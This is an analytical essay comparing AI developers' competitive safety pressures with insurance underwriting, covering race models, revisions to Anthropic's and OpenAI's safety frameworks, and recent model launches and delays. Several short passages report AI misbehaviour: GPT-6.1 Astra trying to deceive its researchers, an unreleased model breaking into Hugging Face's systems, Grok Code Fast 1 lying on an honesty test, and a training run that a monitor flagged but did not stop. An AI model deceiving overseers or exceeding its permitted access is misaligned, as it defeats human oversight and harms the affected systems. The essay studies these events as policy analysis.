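Like sound insurers, AI developers have future profits (quasi-rents) to protect. Choi and his co-authors describe how users' data can improve a model, how a good model can help build the next one, and how customers find it harder to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suspected that competitive pressures would be stronger in AI than in the car or chemical industries because the winner takes all.

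Others think the advantage of being first is exaggerated. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy AI advances, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would keep a pioneer dominant. Askell and her co-authors also cite research suggesting that companies often do better by entering later, when they can learn from the pioneer's spending. If so, a few extra weeks of testing would do a developer little harm. But developers may still rush if they believe falling behind would be disastrous.

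Like an insurer, a successful AI developer has a reason to be cautious because it has valuable future profits to protect. But its decisions are harder to split into small ones. An insurer can refuse one bad policy and keep its other customers, whereas a developer that holds back its best model puts its whole business at a disadvantage.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An insurer can set and correct its prices using thousands of claims, all measured in money. AI developers have no common unit for measuring harms as different as a leaked password and an engineered virus, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a lack of incident reporting makes it difficult to judge how well safety practices work. A developer could therefore misjudge its risks for longer than an insurer. But it can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, whereas an insurer cannot test in advance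 what next year's lawsuits will cost.

The two industries also compete differently. Insurance customers want low prices, but few customers want an AI model because it has had less testing. Lower safety standards help a developer compete only if they speed up a release, save money or computing power, or make the model more useful, for example by making it refuse fewer requests. Some safeguards may attract customers, since people will pay more for a safer product if they can recognize one.

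Another difference is that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, while more than 200 sold US general liability insurance in the early 1980s. Members of a small group can more easily watch one another and reach agreements. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

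In September, leading AI companies agreed with the White House on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement shows that rivals can accept common terms, but it doesn't show that they will slow down together.

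When an insurer fails, the surviving insurers can take its customers and raise their prices. An extreme AI accident might leave no developer able to learn from the mistake and do better. This shared danger gives AI developers a reason for restraint that insurers lack.

### A race in which knowledge increases the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a simple mathematical model of safety in an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

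score = capability − safety

and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. First suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the cut gains it *dse*/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case the cut adds *d* to the risk of disaster, at a cost of *d*/*n*. The gain and the cost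 are equal when

*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

with *s* limited to 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a larger μ makes skill matter more than corner-cutting and leads to more safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take greater risks. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

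| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams that know nothing both choose complete safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%, but it may now cause a disaster, so its expected payoff falls to 0.49.

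Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses complete safety, its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. The leader must then cut its safety too, and the pressure continues until the leader reaches 0.3, where the rival could not win even with no precautions. With enmity of 0.5, the leader could stop at 0.6, because the rival would gain nothing by taking the extra risk needed to win. Knowing the gap is dangerous because each team can tell when a small cut in safety would decide the race.

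The pattern has exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if all the teams' capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can also reduce the risk, because they make it less likely that a weak team taking large risks will win.

The model has a single finish line, and the teams choose their safety levels only once. Real developers release one AI system after another, so they can respond to what their rivals do.

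### What changes when rivals can respond

Askell and her co-authors describe safety as a problem of cooperation, in which each company maintains its standards as long as it expects the others to do the same. Cooperation is easier when:

- companies trust one another
- they all gain a lot from cooperating
- a company that cooperates loses little if a rival cheats
- a company that cheats gains little
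- they all lose a lot if everyone cheats

Frontier AI fits the last condition much better than insurance does. But a developer that expects a large reward for being first could gain a lot by cheating and lose a lot by being the only one to cooperate.

Askell and her co-authors also ask why drug companies generally don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they too benefit from selling products early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Competition is therefore most dangerous when firms don't pay for the harm their products cause.

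*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

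Here secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide a new AI model for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by abandoning restraint. Armstrong and his co-authors reach the opposite conclusion because the teams in their analysis can use information to judge how close the race is, but not to reward a rival's restraint.

The answer is more complicated in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again and neither firm is sure that its rival would ever be willing to stop. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

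Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing that are difficult to separate in the insurance data. Each lab ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, and each hopes to win customers from them. In Gan's model, a lab accepts a month's delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the figures are 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25%. If the labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the requirement would be only 0.25%.

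| | Length of the most dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| All three follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the probability would be 33%. In this model, fear of losing business therefore matters more than harm a lab doesn't bear itself. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The model also leaves out harm to the public, which is central to the comparison with insurance.

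In Gan's model, if every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only about 54%, because the labs would respond by racing faster. A regulator who looked only at safety spending would overestimate the improvement.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They devote a larger share to speed when there are more competitors. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, this is because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so they may as well try to win.

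The models differ on whether one careful company can slow the others. In the UChicago Harris account, competitors slow down if a company credibly commits to safety. In Gan's model, they slow down only partly, and if the prize is small relative to the rest of a lab's value, a little restraint by one lab can make its rivals speed up.

Three of these models explain how fast AI developers move better than they explain the safety standards developers keep. Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed in the main analysis, and Fudenberg and Koh let safety knowledge advance at a rate the firms cannot change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar assumption in a race between two equal players. As a result, none of the three can represent a company's decision to skip a test.

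*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about that choice. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their own early choices, their opponents' behavior and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so willingness to take risks doesn't fully explain their choices. But the participants had much less at stake than the head of an AI company does.

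### Five predictions about AI developers

The insurance theories and the race models agree that competition can weaken standards, but they differ about who gives way and when.

| | Insurance theories | Race models |
|---|---|---|
| Who loosens first? | Firms with little to lose, or with the most optimistic estimates | Close rivals, sometimes including the leader |
| When is the pressure strongest? | When capital is plentiful or rivals are cutting prices | When the race is close and the prize is large |
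| Does greater danger make firms more careful? | Not if others bear the loss | It can, if the firms share the loss and can respond to one another |
| What happens after a very large loss? | Some firms leave, and the survivors can tighten their standards | The race usually ends |

These differences suggest five predictions about AI developers. Each concerns safety standards relative to the danger of the models.

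1. Developers shorten testing or accept weaker evidence of safety more often when a close rival has just released a comparable model or is about to. If they do so just as often at other times, or only after learning that a test was useless, competition is probably not the cause.
2. Developers that have fallen behind loosen their standards before the leaders do. If the leaders loosen first as their advantage shrinks, that would count against this prediction and support the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.
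3. When one developer drops a costly safeguard, more careful developers weaken theirs within about a year. The prediction fails if they keep the safeguard even while losing customers to the rival that dropped it.
4. Protection against dangers that customers cannot see weakens more than protection against faults they notice. Equal or larger cuts to ordinary reliability testing would be evidence against this.
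5. Developers that think the danger to everyone has increased slow down only if they can check that their rivals are slowing too. A long and costly delay by one developer acting alone would contradict this, as would continued racing after the developers had found a reliable way to check on one another.

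## What have AI developers changed in their written safety commitments?

If careful developers weaken their safeguards after a rival drops one, the change may appear in their safety frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Both companies have added and dropped promises, and both now let some safeguards depend on what rivals do.

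### Anthropic's promise to stop

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold came with a set of protections, and Anthropic had to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold before those protections were ready.

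The promise had an exception from the start, in a footnote that Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 the exception applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened it in the second version, of October 2024, so that the company could lower its own safeguards if a rival was on course to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

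On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, keeps the new structure, which separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plans are fairly modest. It will maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model was a commitment in earlier versions of its policy, but is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic weakened its promises about future protections but, as Williams and Freund stress, did not lower any already in place.

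Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers its released models and some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on that comparison with rivals, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

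The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the system in October 2026, almost three months early.

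### Safeguards that depend on rivals

An appendix to the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do about a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. Its response depends on where its rivals stand. The table compares this approach with earlier versions of the policy.

| Situation | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Strong safeguards, or a pause | Strong safeguards, or a delay for as long as the lead lasts |
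| Rivals are close and all have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards, or a pause | Safeguards at least as good as theirs, or a delay |
| Rivals are close and one has weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic's own plans, with no duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which of these applies | Strong safeguards, or a pause | Anthropic uses its judgment |

In the first three situations, the old and new promises differ less than the removal of the pause suggests. The biggest difference is in the last row. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

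The starting point matters because the stricter duties require a lot of evidence. Anthropic must match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety case. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all four met it would be only 41%, and Anthropic would still need to find out that they had. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

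The policy therefore requires the least when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when the race models predict the most pressure. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead. Anthropic's promise to delay until it no longer has "a significant lead" follows almost the same rule. Its promise to match careful rivals resembles the conditional cooperation that Askell and colleagues describe.

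Anthropic can still be stricter than its policy requires. In April 2026 it added a statement that it might pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company postponed training its next model in November by at least six weeks.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI's policy was not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Its new framework allows it to release a model with "High" capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

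That sounds looser, but it may not have changed much in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions the company used to rerun its capability tests on models with the safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. So a dangerous model could presumably have passed under the old rule too, if its safeguards held up during the tests.

The framework also has a section on rivals. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must then:

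- judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it.

Suppose protection could be scored from 0 to 100. OpenAI requires 90, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with protection scored at 40. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could lower its requirement to 41, and so could another careful developer with the same clause. Neither could push the other below 40, so the clause prevents an endless decline, but it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can lower their protection.

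The condition about overall risk might stop them sooner, but each company would apply it alone. If the rival's model created a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, a developer that relaxed its safeguards might add only 0.2 percentage points and reasonably call that small. If five developers each added that much, the chance would rise to 3%. Insurers that match a price cut have the same problem, because each adds only a little to the market's shortfall.

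The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is the most useful part for an outsider, since OpenAI could not use the clause secretly without breaking its own policy. However, rivals can also influence its decisions less visibly. OpenAI tells its safety advisers to consider the baseline risk from other developers' models, among other factors, when they judge whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. The framework does not require a public statement each time this affects a decision.

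### Tightening and loosening, often on the same day

Most of these revisions made some rules stricter and others weaker. The table lists the main changes.

| Date | Document | Added or tightened | Removed or loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; outside experts' input on assessments | Full tests every six months instead of three; a wider exception for careless rivals |
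| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A threshold for helping governments' weapons programs | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | A separate category for AI that improves itself; safeguards against models that act against their developers' wishes | Persuasion as a risk category; full tracking of nuclear and radiological risks |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | None | Security against sophisticated insiders, at the level then planned |
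| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmaps; a category for sabotage by AI | The promise to stop; nuclear and radiological risks |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Outside reviews at the Trust's request; a notice of every redaction | Access to complete Risk Reports for all regular staff (now at least 200 people) |

The promise to stop matters more than a notice about redactions, so counting the entries would not show whether the standards became stricter overall. Some removals also have ordinary explanations. For example, Anthropic argued in 2025 that a few insiders who might steal a model added little to the biological risk, which came mainly from large numbers of people using the model without safeguards.

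A developer can also remove a risk category from one document and later include it in another. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025 and said it would handle the risk through other policies. A year later, to meet new legal requirements, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for nuclear and radiological weapons.

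Fortune reported that experts also disagreed about OpenAI's revision, with several praising the clearer risk categories and others expressing concerns. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside assessment, found the new text more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the text wasn't much of a commitment because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

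The spread of safety frameworks is a simpler case of tightening, because a developer without one has promised nothing in writing. A dozen companies now have one, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But according to Anthropic, over 16 had committed to follow such plans before the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

Companies also borrow from one another. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which risks to track. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has long predicted such imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the footnotes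 in OpenAI's framework support his account. They also show that companies can copy stricter rules, not only looser ones.

### Rules that changed as models approached them

Developers changed several of their rules when those rules were about to constrain them. In the earliest case, a minor one, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the next version of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work.

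Anthropic made a more important change to its rules for AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be sure. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold to a doubling of the pace of AI progress and dropped the requirement to make the formal case.

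In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again, clarifying that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing it if other factors slowed progress by as much. The company was close to the threshold at about that time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from unpublished figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not.

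On November 10, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A company rewriting the rule only to avoid triggering it would not have done that, even though the rewrite looks like what the engineering underwriters did when they adjusted a pricing tool until cheap policies passed.

The declaration fits one of Anthropic's arguments for the new policy. Williams and Freund report the argument that if crossing a threshold could force a pause, the company has a reason not to admit crossing it. Version 3.4 attaches milder consequences, such as closer monitoring and security research, and Anthropic declared the threshold met within months. This candor came with a weaker commitment, because crossing the threshold no longer obliges the company to stop. The announcement was also easy to miss, since Zinner found no separate notice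 of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

OpenAI's rules came under similar pressure. In 2025, OpenAI promised in its safety framework to halt development at the highest risk level, "Critical", but it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On August 18, 2026, after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The same day, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards.

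The promise to halt is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are good enough for work to continue. Still, its next announcement was stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of frontier training run. OpenAI said it was preparing a framework to formalize this.

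### Did competition cause the changes?

One explanation for the loosening is that developers are matching their rivals, as a sound insurer matches a price it knows is too low. Anthropic comes close to saying this when it argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

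But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". If so, it was not responding to a rival that had dropped a safeguard, and it behaved more like an insurer that announces, before anyone has cut prices, that it will not be the only one to keep prices high. Version 3.0 therefore only partly fits the prediction that careful developers weaken a safeguard within a year of a rival dropping it. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, widened its exception for careless rivals six months before OpenAI published its clause, so the order of events also does not fit a simple story of a careless firm corrupting a careful one.

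The other explanation is that developers replaced promises they could not keep with ones they can. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, emphasizes how much effort the existing protections took and says the highest level of security is not currently possible. He accepts that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change. He also thinks sufficient regulation does not look likely.

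Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, version 3.0 changed the company's words more than its safety standard. But they acknowledge that even a doubtful promise put some pressure on Anthropic, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

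The two explanations are easier to separate for security than for the pause. A company cannot install protection that nobody knows how to build, whatever its rivals do. Any company can stop training a model, however, so Anthropic's promise to pause was impossible to keep only in the sense that pausing might harm the company too much while others continued. For the pause, the two explanations are therefore nearly the same.

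Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blames the companies for this. In Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund make a milder criticism, arguing that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

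Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish the explanations:

- **Timing.** Matching should follow a rival's release or a rival's weaker rule. Unworkable promises should fall when their deadlines or thresholds approach, even if the company is far ahead. The changes so far came near thresholds, but the leading developers were also close to one another, so the dates do not settle it.
- **What happens when a safeguard becomes affordable.** If strong security against government hackers became cheap and Anthropic adopted it at once, the old promise was probably just too hard. If the company still waited for its rivals, competition would be the better explanation.
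- **Internal records.** Minutes of the decisions could show whether managers discussed technical obstacles or lost customers. They would play the role that dated price quotes would play in insurance.
- **OpenAI's rewritten framework.** If OpenAI dropped its promise to halt at the Critical level by February 2027, a year after Anthropic dropped its own, that would fit the matching explanation. Keeping or strengthening the promise would count against it.

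In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law requiring every developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, which is between a sixth and a quarter of that time. Waiting takes no new technology, so technical difficulty does not explain the gap. A first trial might be short for practical reasons, but competition more likely explains most of the difference.

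## Has the way AI developers test and release models become less careful?

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. By 2025, the company sometimes gave testers less than a week with a new model, according to an April Financial Times report summarized in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for late 2026. The other evidence up to then is mixed. Developers have launched models in ways that strained their own rules, but have also held back some of their most capable ones.

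### Less time for testing

According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the testing told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough and that testers had less time and fewer resources. One current tester called the change "reckless".

Shorter testing isn't always worse. GPT-4 was a large step forward, while many later releases were updates of models OpenAI had already examined, and software can now run checks that people used to do by hand. The report also exaggerates the typical change by comparing an unusually long test with some of the shortest recent ones. But none of this explains why OpenAI would also cut the resources for testing.

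OpenAI's release schedule in 2026 left little room for six-month tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, released two more GPT-6 models that month and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. To give testers six months with the finished GPT-6.1, OpenAI would have needed to complete it in April, five months before it released the previous version. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month after saying, around the start of September, that the model needed stronger safeguards, though the company may have started work on them earlier.

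Outside testers' access seems to have held up better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with a variety of outside testers. By October 2026, people were also discussing whether outside evaluators should work inside the companies, a subject covered in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). However, outside testers usually cannot stop a model's release.

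### Three launches that strained the rules

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several disputed launches that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has investigated.

In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit. xAI may have made its models more honest, or it may only have worked on this one until it passed.

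In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. But OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so on its reading, the requirement could never apply without a better test. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

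The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that Google had done additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, users had the new model for a week while the only published evaluation was of its predecessor. That would be a short delay in publication and wouldn't show that Google skipped any tests.

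The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases cannot be used to estimate how many launches followed the rules. In all three cases, though, the company kept its rule but interpreted it leniently, much as the engineering underwriters did with their pricing tool. Anthropic's old policy created a similar temptation, but Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky does not think it led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

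### Accepting customers they used to refuse

Like insurers in a soft market, AI developers have accepted customers they once turned away, in this case armed forces. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Anthropic kept some limits on how its models could be used. In early 2026, it refused to let the US Defense Department use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Axios reports that OpenAI announced a deal hours later to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses.

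Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and the customer quickly found another supplier. The refusal may also have brought in business, because Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart over the following days. An insurer that turns down a bad risk rarely gets that kind of publicity. The episode is only weak evidence about safety standards, because a company can change its mind about military work for political reasons that have little to do with competition.

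### Models that developers held back

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety.

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards make the product less useful to some customers to protect other people from hacking. We would expect competition to erode this kind of protection first.

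Anthropic may have been far enough ahead to wait. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If rivals were also about seven months behind, Anthropic could wait four months and still be first, which fits the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

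OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. NPR calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation.

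OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. It had released GPT-6 Astra weeks before, so it already had a new flagship to sell. It announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over safety. Customers would have noticed a model that went beyond its instructions. Even so, a bad test result stopped a release that OpenAI had planned for the following month.

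Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model brought the total to three delays in eight months by two of the leading companies. That number could rise even if the companies' standards stayed the same, because more capable models will fail a fixed test more often.

### What departing employees said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He considered their safety work real but inadequate to the pressure it was under, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The engineering underwriters gave a similar reason for selling policies they knew were unprofitable.

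Anthropic's leaders conceded much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building.

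Coxon's account of how researchers think is fairly credible because people who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of it. But he trained models and did not decide whether they were ready for release. His main objection was to the race itself, so his testimony is not evidence that testing had become worse.

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years there, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic in early October, he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

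Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. In one case, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese summary of his essay, a monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but did not shut the model down, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the run by hand. Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

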